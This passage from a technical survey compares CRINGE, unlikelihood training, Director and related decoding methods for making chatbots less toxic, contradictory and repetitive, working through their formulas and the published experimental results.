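Adolphs and colleagues describe the model as an "approximate oracle" for the missing correct token, but the loss does not check whether the sampled token is acceptable. If the flagged token at 0.60 and the alternative at 0.25 are both insults, the CRINGE step worked out above raises the second insult's probability to 0.53, while the equivalent unlikelihood step raises it to 0.42. The larger increase occurs only when CRINGE samples the second insult, and it will sometimes sample another token instead.

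Bad alternatives are especially likely once a reply has already gone wrong, because the model bases its predictions on the earlier part of the flagged reply. If that part is "You are a complete", most of the top five continuations may be insults, and the loss will then replace one insult with another. The loss is most useful earlier in the sentence, where the model could still have said something harmless.

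A different problem arises at positions where only one token fits. If the model gives "to" a probability of 0.98 after "Happy", the other candidates share the remaining 0.02, and many of them will be ungrammatical. CRINGE gives nearly the full upward push to one of these candidates, which will probably be unsuitable, while unlikelihood spreads its upward pushes over the rest of the vocabulary. Mu and colleagues attribute the instability of unlikelihood training to these pushes, because each contains the factor p / (1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. But together the pushes only equal the downward push on the flagged token, which can't exceed 1, so the total upward push at such a position is almost the same under both losses.

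The model's alternatives also can't supply facts that it hasn't learned. A model that has learned that a Saint Bernard is small may rank "Great Dane" among its alternatives too. In an example from Adolphs and colleagues, a user asked for a good destination that not many people go to. After two rounds of CRINGE training, the chatbot recommended "non-tourist destinations" in Europe such as Rome, London and Venice. One reply can't show which alternatives were sampled during training, but it shows that the trained model could still produce a fluent and plainly wrong answer.

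The effect of the choice of alternative is easier to see in *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a related method that compares whole replies. *CLICK* used a BlenderBot model to generate 20 replies to each prompt and a classifier to label them toxic or safe. It then trained the model to give a safe reply a higher probability than a toxic one. When each toxic reply was paired with the safe reply ranked just below it in probability, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts was 8.4%. Using the least likely safe reply instead raised that chance to 20.0% and made the output less predictable to a larger model, with a perplexity of 7.37 instead of 6.48.

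This supports drawing alternatives from the model's top predictions, since implausible alternatives gave worse results. However, a classifier had approved every alternative in the CLICK experiment, and CRINGE has no such check. Adolphs and colleagues say they have not fully analysed how the model's quality affects their method, though they found improvements at both 400 million and about 3 billion parameters.

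### Training on fresh mistakes

The iterative part of CRINGE can correct some of these bad alternatives. Adolphs and colleagues first train the model on the original good and flagged examples until it stops improving. The model then generates new replies to the training prompts, and a classifier trained on human-labelled examples labels each reply good or bad, though people could do this instead. They add the labelled replies to the data and train again. The experiments used no more than two rounds of training.

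In the earlier example of the two insults, the first round suppresses one and may promote the other. If the model then uses the second insult in a reply, the classifier can flag it, and the next round will lower its probability. After enough rounds, the most likely remaining token should be acceptable, provided that the classifier recognises each bad one.

The model's own mistakes are also better to train against than many of the original examples. The safety data included toxic comments that people had written on Wikipedia. A chatbot might never produce most of those sentences, so training against them may do little to change its replies. A reply the model has just generated consists of tokens to which the model gave fairly high probability, in contexts that arise from its own output. In Welleck and colleagues' experiments, penalising repeats in the model's own writing reduced repetition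 more than penalising tokens from human-written articles, which fits this reasoning.

The CRINGE experiments don't isolate the effect of training on the model's new mistakes. After a second round of training, the classifier that had labelled the training replies judged 99.9% of replies safe, up from 94.5%. In the FITS conversations, the average F1 stayed at 17.8. But the second round also adds replies that the classifier labelled good, which the model learns to imitate through the likelihood loss. On the BlenderBot 3 data, imitating approved replies accounted for nearly all of the improvement in reward-model ratings, so some of the safety gain may have come from the good replies.

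Zheng and colleagues tested the CRINGE loss on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They describe only the token-level loss, with no second round of training on the model's own replies. The chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 was 43.7%, barely below the 45.0% from training on safe replies alone. The output's perplexity under a larger model was 9.06, the highest of the seven methods compared. CLICK, which trains on the model's own labelled replies from the start, had the 8.4% chance mentioned above. Another round of generating and training lowered this to 5.6% but raised perplexity from 6.48 to 7.71. CLICK also compares whole replies instead of single tokens, so the large gap between it and CRINGE can't be attributed only to training on the model's own mistakes.

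The classifier's errors matter more in this loop than in a single test. If it mislabels an insulting reply as good, that reply enters the next round as a positive example, and the likelihood loss makes every token in it more probable. If it mislabels a harmless reply as bad, the CRINGE loss makes every token in it less probable. Adolphs and colleagues note that α and the number of rounds control the trade-off between removing a fault and preserving the model's other conversational abilities. A developer who sees ordinary replies getting worse can therefore reduce either one.

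## How does Director steer generation with a second output layer?

Unlike the two loss-based methods, Director scores the candidate tokens with a separate output layer, the classifier head, at every step of generation.

### Two heads on one transformer

The body of the model is a transformer, the standard neural network for text. It reads the conversation and the reply so far and produces a list of numbers, h. In the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, h has 1,024 numbers. The language-model head has a row of 1,024 weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying h by a token's row, number by number, and adding the results gives the token's logit.

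The classifier head has the same shape, with its own row of weights for each token, and gives token i a second score, z_i. It then applies the sigmoid function to each score separately:

P_class(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

The second output layer's value for token i is the estimated probability that the token is wanted, given the text before it. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values don't have to add up to one, so the layer can give high values to fifty tokens at one position and low values to nearly all of them at the next.

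Training alternates between batches of ordinary text, which train the language-model head with the likelihood loss, and batches of labelled text, which train the classifier head. The classifier's loss is −log P_class for an approved token and −log(1 − P_class) for a flagged one. The second formula is the unlikelihood loss with a sigmoid probability in place of a softmax one. Its gradient is P_class with respect to the flagged token's score and zero with respect to every other token's score, so rejecting one insult doesn't directly raise the score of another. Both losses also adjust the shared transformer, and a weight sets how much the classifier's loss counts.

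If each label covers a whole reply, "Happy" is labeled unwanted in the Saint Bernard reply and wanted in every approved reply that starts the same way. With enough data, the classifier's value for "Happy" should approach the share of replies with that opening that people approved.

### The rule for combining the heads

The aim is to find the probability of a token given that the reply is a wanted one. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of the two quantities that the heads estimate:

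P(token | context, wanted) = P(token | context) × P(wanted | context, token) / P(wanted | context)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities. The first factor comes from the language-model head and the second from the classifier head. Arora and colleagues add an exponent, γ, that sets the classifier's strength:

P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_class(token)^γ / Z

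Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With γ = 0 the classifier has no effect, and with γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule.

Suppose the language-model head gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the classifier head gives the first token 0.1 and each of the others 0.9. With γ = 1, the products are 0.06, 0.225, 0.09 and 0.045, which add up to 0.42. The first token's new probability is 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14.

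| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model head | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Classifier head | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Combined, γ = 1 | 0.143 | 0.536 | 0.214 | 0.107 |
| Combined, γ = 5 | 0.00003 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Token 2 remains five times as likely as token 4 at either strength, whereas the unlikelihood step on the same four probabilities raised that ratio to nearly seven. If token 2 is also an insult and the classifier gives it 0.1, tokens 3 and 4 get almost all the probability at γ = 5. But the classifier changes the probabilities only when its values differ between tokens. If all four tokens get 0.1, the factor cancels and the probabilities stay as they were. So if the reply has already reached "You are a complete" and every likely continuation is an insult, Director has few alternatives to steer towards.

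If γ = 1 and the classifier gives the exact probability that the model's own continuation of an unfinished reply will turn out acceptable, the classifier's factors cancel from one step to the next, leaving only its value for the finished reply. The model would then produce replies with the same frequencies as if it generated ordinary ones and discarded the unwanted ones, but without having to generate replies that it discards. Director's classifier only approximates this probability because it learns from labelled text that other people or models wrote.

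Larger values of γ depart from Bayes' rule. For this reason, Yang and Klein (2021), who use the same factorisation in *FUDGE*, choose not to strengthen the classifier, though they note that doing so would be trivial. Arora and colleagues' best models used γ = 5 against toxic replies, 1 against contradictions and 0.8 against repetition. A high γ magnifies small differences. If people approved 80% of replies that start with "Sorry" and 60% of those that start with "Happy", the classifier would favour "Sorry" by a factor of 1.3 at γ = 1 and 4.2 at γ = 5, although neither word is objectionable.

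Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to scoring an unfinished reply by the average score of its continuations. In their example, one beginning leads equally often to the best reply, which scores 6, and to a terrible one, which scores −6. Its average is 0, so it ranks below a beginning that always leads to a mediocre reply scoring 4. They criticize other guiding methods, but Director's classifier also learns an average when labels cover whole replies. The objection is strongest when later steps could avoid the terrible ending.

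### One pass instead of many

FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, does not change the language model and instead trains a separate classifier on unfinished text. To choose between "You are a complete stranger" and "You are a complete idiot", FUDGE has to append each candidate word and run the classifier on both versions. Yang and Klein limit the computation by scoring only the 200 most likely tokens at each step and using small classifiers. FUDGE can enforce rules that the language model rarely satisfies by itself. Given the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets, GPT-2 never wrote a second line with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending, but with FUDGE it succeeded 44% of the time.

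Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, proposed a version that needs less computation, called PACER, for a chatbot that played a character and sometimes took on its partner's identity. PACER runs the classifier at only a fraction of positions, such as 5%, and for about ten candidates, then uses it again to rank the finished replies. Human judges found mistaken identity in 4.3% of the chatbot's messages with PACER and 6.5% without it.

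Director's classifier head has a row of weights for each candidate token, so it can score the entire vocabulary from a single h without feeding any candidate into the network. The transformer has already computed h for the language-model head, and it can reuse its computations for earlier tokens because neither head depends on later ones. The extra computation per step is one more output layer.

This efficiency limits what the classifier can represent, since the same 1,024 numbers determine the scores of all tokens. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) analyse this limit in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. In their example, a model may mention some people's names but not others, and whether a surname is allowed depends on the first name before it. With enough names, a one-pass scorer can't reproduce the required scores exactly, but a model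 that reads each full name can. The limit is looser for Director, which only has to put each score on the right side of a yes-or-no boundary. In their experiments on toxicity and sentiment, a one-pass scorer trained to imitate a slower one controlled the output about as well, so the limit seems not to matter much for toxicity. They did not test contradiction, which depends more on context.

### Classifier outputs without labels

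A labelled token trains only one output of the classifier head. If a flagged reply contains "idiot" after "You are a complete", the loss lowers the score of "idiot" in that context but doesn't provide a target for "stranger", "genius" or any other word. During generation, however, the model multiplies every word's language-model probability by its classifier score. Some of those scores may be inaccurate, and a high γ would amplify the errors.

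Troshin and colleagues describe the data as a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, in which most cells are empty. If each token appeared only in approved text or only in flagged text, a classifier could fit the labels by giving each token the same score in every context, which would make it a list of bad words. Common words such as "Happy" appear in both, so a fixed score can't fit all their labels. But if an insult appears only in flagged text, the labels don't show that its context matters. A network that has learned language from other text may still generalise better than a word list.

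Arora and colleagues' remedy, explicit label normalization, adds a loss that pulls all the unlabelled outputs towards 0.5. It raised the share of acceptable replies from 90.3% to 93.3% in the safety test and from 92.1% to 94.2% in the contradiction test, with slightly higher F1 in both. It made almost no difference to repetition.

However, a value of 0.5 still puts a token at a disadvantage when other tokens score higher. At γ = 5, a token at 0.9 gains a factor of 19 over a token at 0.5. A good word that never appeared in an approved example in a similar context could therefore lose most of its probability to words that did.

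### Tests on toxic and contradictory replies

The main experiments started from the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. In the safety experiments, the researchers trained the classifier head on comments and messages that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, then prompted the chatbot with toxic comments from Wikipedia. Most of the training examples were single comments without a conversation, so they used each comment as both the message and the reply to it. In the contradiction experiments, they used DECODE, a dataset of dialogues in which people had marked contradictory replies. FUDGE, PACER and the reranker all used classifiers with 300 million parameters.

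| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Seconds | Consistent replies | F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7% | 15.9 | 0.23 | 77.0% | 17.1 | 0.20 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 15.3 | 0.25 | 87.0% | 17.1 | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 15.4 | 1.99 | 88.0% | 16.3 | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 15.5 | 3.73 | 91.5% | 17.7 | 7.56 |
| Director | 90.3% | 15.6 | 0.32 | 92.1% | 17.1 | 0.19 |
| Director with label normalization | 93.3% | 15.8 | 0.29 | 94.2% | 17.3 | 0.24 |

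*The first three columns of figures are for the safety test and the last three for the contradiction test. F1 comes from ordinary conversations, and seconds are per reply.*

On safety, Director did far better than the alternatives. The reranker had the advantage of choosing replies with the same classifier that later graded them, but it could choose only among beam search candidates, which tend to resemble one another. On contradiction, the plain version of Director was only 0.6 points ahead of PACER and had a lower F1, so its clearest advantage there was speed.

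FUDGE may have scored poorly on safety partly because its guidance was weaker. Arora and colleagues describe multiplying the language model's probabilities by FUDGE's classifier probabilities without an exponent, whereas Director used an exponent of γ = 5 on this task. On the contradiction task, where Director's γ was 1, the two methods' scores were much closer. FUDGE could also promote only the language model's ten most probable tokens, and after a toxic message most of those might have been toxic.

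FUDGE and PACER took roughly 9 to 39 times as long as the original model. PACER was slower than FUDGE in both tests, although it was designed to save time. Small differences in the timings mean little, because a version of Director with frozen weights took 0.52 seconds per reply on the safety test, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary version, even though both do the same calculations for each token.

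The researchers repeated the safety test with a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot and the same training settings. The original model's replies were safe 56.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for FUDGE, 66.6% for reranking, 71.4% for PACER and 86.2% for Director. F1 was between 15.4 and 15.8 for all five. With Director, the larger model was somewhat less safe than the smaller one, but Director's lead over the next best method was about the same.

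Human judges also compared Director with the original model on 150 toxic prompts. They rated 107 of Director's replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the original model's (36%). They preferred Director's reply in 67 cases and the original model's in 17, with 66 ties. The automatic classifier rated both models much safer than the judges did, but the improvement was similar on both measures. The judges didn't see replies from FUDGE, PACER or the reranker, so the ranking of the guiding methods is based only on classifiers.

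In the repetition experiment, GPT-2 continued news articles and other web text, and a program marked each token that belonged to a repeated sequence, so the classifier head learned from labels on individual tokens instead of whole texts. A score that roughly counts repeated tokens fell from 74.8 to 20.5, which is between the scores for token-level and sequence-level unlikelihood training. F1 barely changed, from 11.7 to 11.5. Director's continuations were also shorter, about 30 tokens instead of 51, which leaves less room for repetition. To rule this out as the main cause, the researchers fixed the length at 60 tokens with a larger GPT-2. The average number of repeated three-token sequences still fell from 12.1 to 1.4.

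### Why the transformer has to change too

Developers can also freeze the transformer and the language-model head and train only the classifier head, so that setting γ to 0 restores the original model exactly. In Arora and colleagues' tests, however, this version produced safe replies only 77.5% of the time, down from 90.3% without freezing. Its repetition score was 34.3, compared with 22.9 for the equivalent unfrozen model, and on contradiction it lost less than a point. They attribute the losses to a weaker classifier, since a single layer can use only the information that the transformer already puts into h. In preliminary experiments, adding layers to the classifier improved accuracy but required more memory and time.

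Training the whole network avoids this problem but also changes the language model. In some experiments, the perplexity of the language-model head rose slightly, presumably because the same transformer now has to serve two tasks. Turning off the classifier therefore doesn't fully restore the original chatbot.

The operator can still adjust γ for each use. A chatbot for children could run at a higher setting than a tool for novelists, with the same weights, although reply quality declines as γ rises. The classifier head also gives every token a value, which shows which parts of a reply it rates as undesirable. In one toxic reply that the researchers examined, the offensive words were in the lowest tenth of the vocabulary by classifier value.

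These benefits require access to the model's weights, whereas FUDGE needs only the language model's output probabilities. A developer can also reuse FUDGE's classifier with any model that splits text into the same tokens, whereas Director's classifier head works only with the transformer it was trained with.

### When the two heads share their parameters

Adolphs and colleagues tested a smaller version, "Director shared", that has no second set of rows. It computes the classifier's score from the ordinary logit s_i:

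P_class(i) = sigmoid(a × s_i + b)

Only a and b are new, so the model gains two parameters instead of an entire layer. The shared version's replies were judged safe 94.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the paper's implementation of the full Director. On contradiction, the shared version scored 92.5% and the full Director 94.7%, but the shared version had the higher F1, at 18.4 against 17.4.

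The shared version loses most of Director's ability to steer generation. As long as a is positive, a token with a higher logit also gets a higher classifier value. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore never changes the order of the tokens, and greedy search picks the same token at any γ. The model can avoid a flagged token only if training has already lowered its logit, as in the loss-based methods. The loss on a flagged token is log(1 + exp(a × s_flagged + b)), which is nearly the same penalty as in the sigmoid baseline that scored 94.7% in the same safety test. The shared version's high safety score therefore suggests that much of the improvement can come from training the logits against flagged text, without a separate classifier during generation.

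### Similar designs since 2022

Researchers in reinforcement learning arrived at a similar structure in ILQL, which *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes. ILQL adds a head that estimates the value Q of each next token and another that estimates the value V of the text so far. It multiplies the language model's probability by exp(η × (Q − V)), where η sets the strength. V is the same for every candidate token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the rule matches Director's with Q in place of log P_class and η in place of γ. Q estimates future reward, while Director's classifier gives a yes-or-no judgement. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses linear heads of this kind, with one output per vocabulary token, for models that carry out tasks such as online shopping.

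Dinh and Niehues (2026) describe the closest match to Director's classifier head in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*. They add a second vocabulary-sized layer with sigmoid outputs to a frozen language model. To make up for the missing labels, they treat the correct token as a positive example and ten randomly sampled tokens as negative ones, leaving out any that the language model rates highly because those may be valid alternatives. On English-to-German translations by a small model, the head's scores correlated with estimated quality at 0.59, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary probabilities. But the head only grades the text and doesn't affect which tokens the model writes.

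*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) steers generation with an attached head. Its generator recommends products by writing them as short sequences of codes, and a lightweight scoring head adjusts the beam search at each step. Training the head does not disturb the generator, so the method is closer to the frozen version of Director, but it generates product codes instead of conversation.

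Rashid and colleagues move the scoring into a separate reward model, which, like Director's second output layer, scores all possible next tokens in a single call. They add its scores to the language model's log-probabilities, which is Director's rule in logarithmic form. Generating a text took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that score candidates one at a time. The language model stays unchanged, but the operator has to run a second network.

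*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can be steered well with its weights frozen. The method fits a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's internal representations, then favours tokens that move the text to the non-toxic side. On a standard set of difficult prompts, it had a toxicity score of 0.426, compared with 0.481 for a method with a separate reward model, at similar perplexity. It judges the text after each candidate token has been added, whereas Director has to judge candidates from the preceding text alone. The paper also tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, while the frozen BlenderBot had 400 million. Either difference could explain why the frozen model provided enough information in this paper but BlenderBot did not.

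## Which method did best on the same dialogue tasks?

Adolphs and colleagues tested unlikelihood, Director and CRINGE on three dialogue tasks. CRINGE with two rounds of training scored highest on safety and contradiction, and tied with one-round CRINGE on FITS. It beat unlikelihood by a large margin on toxic replies, and a different grading system confirmed this. Its lead over Director is much less certain, and in another research group's safety test, Director did far better than both CRINGE and unlikelihood.

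### The shared tasks

The safety and contradiction tasks come from the Director experiments. In the safety task, the chatbot answers toxic comments, and in the contradiction task, it continues conversations from DECODE. The base model and the two classifiers that grade the replies are also the same as in those experiments.

The third task uses BlenderBot 2 and the Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search (FITS) dataset. To build the dataset, Xu and colleagues asked 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. The workers described 1,108 tasks and how they would judge success. One wanted to hear about small hypoallergenic dog breeds and their temperaments, and another wanted help choosing gravel for a driveway. For each conversation, a crowdworker then picked one of two random tasks and asked a chatbot for help over several messages.

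When a worker rejected a reply, the chatbot had to continue from the worker's own search query, chosen search result or replacement reply. This kept conversations from stalling after a mistake, and reviewers judged that 90% of the conversations completed the task. The dataset has over 14,000 conversations with about 105,000 chatbot replies, and workers accepted 57% of those replies. Part of the test data covers 114 tasks that don't appear in the training data.

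On FITS, the score is F1 overlap with replies written by people. The number of test examples almost exactly matches the number of replies that workers rewrote, which suggests that the score measures how closely a model matches one worker's correction of an earlier chatbot's failed reply.

| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Consistent replies | F1 | FITS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 | 14.9 |
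| Reranking | 74.6% | 15.3 | 87.0% | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| Director, shared heads | 94.4% | 16.2 | 92.5% | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 | 17.8 |

*The first two F1 columns come from ordinary conversations, and the last is an average over all the FITS evaluation data.*

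The safety and contradiction scores have no margins of error, but Director's scores in two papers give a rough idea of how much they can vary. Arora and colleagues reported that 90.3% of Director's replies were safe, or 93.3% with label normalization. Adolphs and colleagues trained their own version and got 95.2% from the same grader. On contradiction, Arora and colleagues reported 92.1%, or 94.2% with label normalization, and Adolphs and colleagues got 94.7%.

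Retraining the same method can therefore change the result by several points. One round of CRINGE was 0.7 points behind Director on safety and 0.6 ahead on contradiction, so the two were effectively tied. Unlikelihood trailed by about 8 points on safety, a gap that is harder to attribute to retraining. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain it either, because Adolphs and colleagues tried four penalty weights for unlikelihood, the same number as for CRINGE.

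A possible reason is that many flagged examples in the safety data are human comments that the chatbot was unlikely to write, and unlikelihood often pushes more weakly than CRINGE on improbable tokens. The flagged replies in FITS came from chatbots, including BlenderBot 2 itself, so the model probably gave their tokens higher probability. On FITS, unlikelihood came within 0.3 points of CRINGE. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

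### When the grader also labels the training data

CRINGE scored 99.9% on safety, but the classifier that graded the finished model had also labelled replies for the second round of training. If the classifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of insult, the second round teaches the model to imitate those insults, and the final test counts them as safe.

The other methods have a milder version of this problem. They and the grader were trained on the same three safety datasets, so the methods may share the grader's errors. But only the second round of CRINGE trained on the grader's judgements of the model's replies.

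Adolphs and colleagues therefore used Perspective, the separate toxicity-scoring service, to regrade the replies to both the validation prompts, which developers use to choose settings, and the test prompts.

| Method | Original grader, test | Perspective, validation | Perspective, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Director | 95.2% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
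| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Perspective rated 99.9% of replies safe after the second round, up from 97.5% after the first, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the first grader's quirks. But under Perspective, CRINGE lost its lead of nearly 5 points over Director, which scored 0.1 points higher.

Director's perfect score may be partly luck, since it scored 97.7% on the validation prompts, compared with 99.6% for two rounds of CRINGE. Perspective was also the more lenient test: 77% of the original model's replies passed it, and differences between methods are hard to measure when they all score close to 100%. It is safest to conclude that Director and two rounds of CRINGE both removed nearly all the toxicity that Perspective can detect, while unlikelihood left somewhat more.

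The contradiction task has only one grader, a classifier trained on the same DECODE data as the classifier that CRINGE uses for labelling. Some of the second round's improvement from 95.3% to 96.5% could therefore come from the model learning mistakes that the two classifiers share. On FITS, which is scored without a classifier, the second round left the average unchanged at 17.8.

### A safety test by another research group

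Jason Weston of Meta co-wrote the papers that introduced all three methods, and several of his colleagues worked on more than one. This makes the comparison easier to control, because the same team had the code and data for each method. However, the team that ran the main comparison had also just designed the method that did best in it.

Zheng and colleagues tested all three methods against CLICK, their own method, which compares whole replies. They used a BlenderBot model of about the same size and provocative conversations from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. For each conversation, a classifier checked whether any of 25 replies was toxic.

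Human judges also compared replies from CLICK with replies from each of the other methods on 100 prompts, with three judges for each comparison.

| Method | At least one toxic reply in 25 | Variety of word pairs | Judged less toxic than CLICK | Judged more toxic than CLICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on safe replies only | 45.0% | 0.40 | n/a | n/a |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 0.42 | 10% | 37% |
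| CRINGE, token-level loss | 43.7% | 0.42 | 11% | 36% |
| Director | 16.4% | 0.26 | 20% | 21% |

*Variety is the number of distinct two-word sequences across the 25 replies, adjusted for length.*

Unlikelihood and CRINGE did almost no better than leaving out the toxic examples, while Director cut the risk by nearly two-thirds. Zheng and colleagues tuned each method on validation data rather than running the competitors with arbitrary settings.

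But the measure favours a chatbot that repeats itself. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are toxic. The chance that at least one of its 25 replies to a prompt is toxic is about 40% if the replies are independent of one another, but only 2% if they are all the same. Director's replies were much less varied than those of the other two methods, so its advantage per reply may be smaller than it appears in the table.

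The human judgements, which don't depend on 25 attempts, also favour Director. Judges rated its replies less toxic than CLICK's about as often as more toxic, whereas unlikelihood and CRINGE lost to CLICK more than three times as often as they won. This is the closest thing to a human comparison of the three methods, though the judges never saw the three methods' replies side by side.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why CRINGE did well in one and badly in the other. Zheng and colleagues don't mention a second round of CRINGE training. Their prompts were conversations designed to provoke the chatbot, while those in the original experiment were single toxic comments. They also trained on one safety dataset instead of three.

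The way the models chose their words may also matter. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, so if CRINGE moves an insult from first place to second, the model may never use it. Zheng and colleagues drew words at random from the most probable tokens, so an insult in second place would still appear in some replies, and making 25 attempts increases the chance of seeing it. Director can reduce the insult's probability almost to zero at a high classifier strength, so it may suit random sampling better. Testing this would require running the same trained models with both methods.

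### Small differences on FITS

The averages on FITS conceal a different order on unfamiliar topics.

| Method | Validation | Test, familiar topics | Test, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 2 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.1 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Director | 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Director, shared heads | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 17.3 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

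On new topics, unlikelihood scored highest, just ahead of one round of CRINGE. The second round raised CRINGE's score on familiar topics by 0.5 but lowered it on new ones by 0.6. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted, learning details of the training topics that don't carry over to others. Unlikelihood also had the best (lowest) average perplexity of the three methods.

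Adolphs and colleagues plotted only the three best settings for each method and found the results fairly stable. However, they chose those settings by average score on the same evaluation data, including the test sets, so the plot probably understates how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

All the trained methods clearly beat the original model on F1, but the differences between them may be a poor measure of the quality of their replies. When a user asked for a little-visited destination, the reference answer was "Fort bragg is a tucked away location that is great to visit." Unlikelihood and Director both recommended popular destinations in the Philippines. Their replies share no words with the reference, so their F1 is 0. After two rounds of CRINGE, the model suggested Rome, London and Venice. This reply is at least as bad, but its F1 is about 13 because it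 contains "to visit". The original BlenderBot 2 asked about the user's favourite place, which also scores about 13 because the reply contains "is" and "to".

Such accidents partly cancel out over 3,500 examples, but a consistent difference in style could still raise or lower a method's average by a fraction of a point without changing how helpful its replies are.

### How people rated Director on FITS

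Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to chatbots trained in several ways on the FITS feedback. The workers judged each reply and rated the whole conversation out of 5. The evaluation compared Director with other uses of the same feedback, but it can't rank the three methods because it didn't include unlikelihood and the CRINGE loss didn't exist yet.

Two of the alternatives, reranking and reward-based learning, also used the good-or-bad judgements. Reward-based learning trained the chatbot to imitate the replies that a reward model ranked highest.

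The other kinds of feedback took people more work to give. They wrote corrections of whole replies, and they gave component feedback, which consisted of better search queries and relevant search results. Director could learn from the component feedback through its language-model head and from the good-or-bad judgements through its classifier head.

| Training | BlenderBot 2: good replies | Rating | Test F1 | SeeKeR: good replies | Rating | Test F1 |
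|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 | 14.7 | 49.3% | 3.52 | 18.2 |
| Reranking | 36.1% | 3.00 | 15.8 | 53.7% | 3.55 | 18.3 |
| Reward-based learning | 36.4% | 2.83 | 14.2 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Director | 37.8% | 3.07 | 16.2 | 55.5% | 3.48 | 18.2 |
| Written corrections | 40.3% | 3.37 | 15.5 | 52.2% | 3.47 | 17.8 |
| Component feedback | 42.0% | 3.35 | 15.5 | 56.7% | 3.64 | 18.6 |
| Director with component feedback | 47.0% | 3.38 | 16.6 | 59.1% | 3.73 | 19.0 |

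*Test F1 is for familiar topics.*

Using only good-or-bad judgements, Director beat reranking by just under 2 percentage points on both base models. The paper reports statistical significance only for improvements over the base models, so the lead over reranking could be due to chance, although it appeared twice.

Director improved SeeKeR by 6.2 points, compared with 2.9 for written corrections, but corrections improved BlenderBot 2 more than Director did. Writing a correction takes much longer than clicking, so Director's result on SeeKeR is encouraging for developers who can collect only clicks.

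The good-or-bad judgements also helped when the chatbot already had component feedback. Adding them through Director raised the share of good replies from 42.0% to 47.0% for BlenderBot 2 and from 56.7% to 59.1% for SeeKeR. These comparisons are the study's clearest evidence that such simple judgements add information that more detailed feedback lacks.

Director did less well on ratings of whole conversations. With good-or-bad judgements alone, these ratings fell slightly on both base models, from 3.09 to 3.07 and from 3.52 to 3.48, even though more of the individual replies were good. The drops are small enough to be chance. The ratings rose clearly only when Director also had component feedback, possibly because a model can avoid bad replies without finding the information a user needs to complete a task.

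Xu and colleagues found that F1 generally agrees with human judgements, and the combined method was best on both measures on familiar topics. But on BlenderBot 2, Director had a higher F1 than written corrections, 16.2 against 15.5, while people accepted fewer of its replies. On SeeKeR, Director left F1 unchanged at 18.2 but raised the share of good replies by more than 6 points. In the later comparison, the methods from Director to CRINGE were all within 1 point of F1, so their scores don't reliably show which chatbot people would have preferred.

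### Repetition outside dialogue

Arora and colleagues compared Director with unlikelihood on one task outside dialogue, the repetition experiment with GPT-2. Here sequence-level unlikelihood did better than Director.

| Method | Repeat score | Repeated single tokens | Repeated three-token sequences | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 74.8 | 25.8 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 51 |
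| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.1 | 14.8 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 37 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.3 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 30 |
| Director, best version | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 30 |
| Blocking repeats during generation | 21.0 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 44 |

*The columns of repeats are averages per continuation.*

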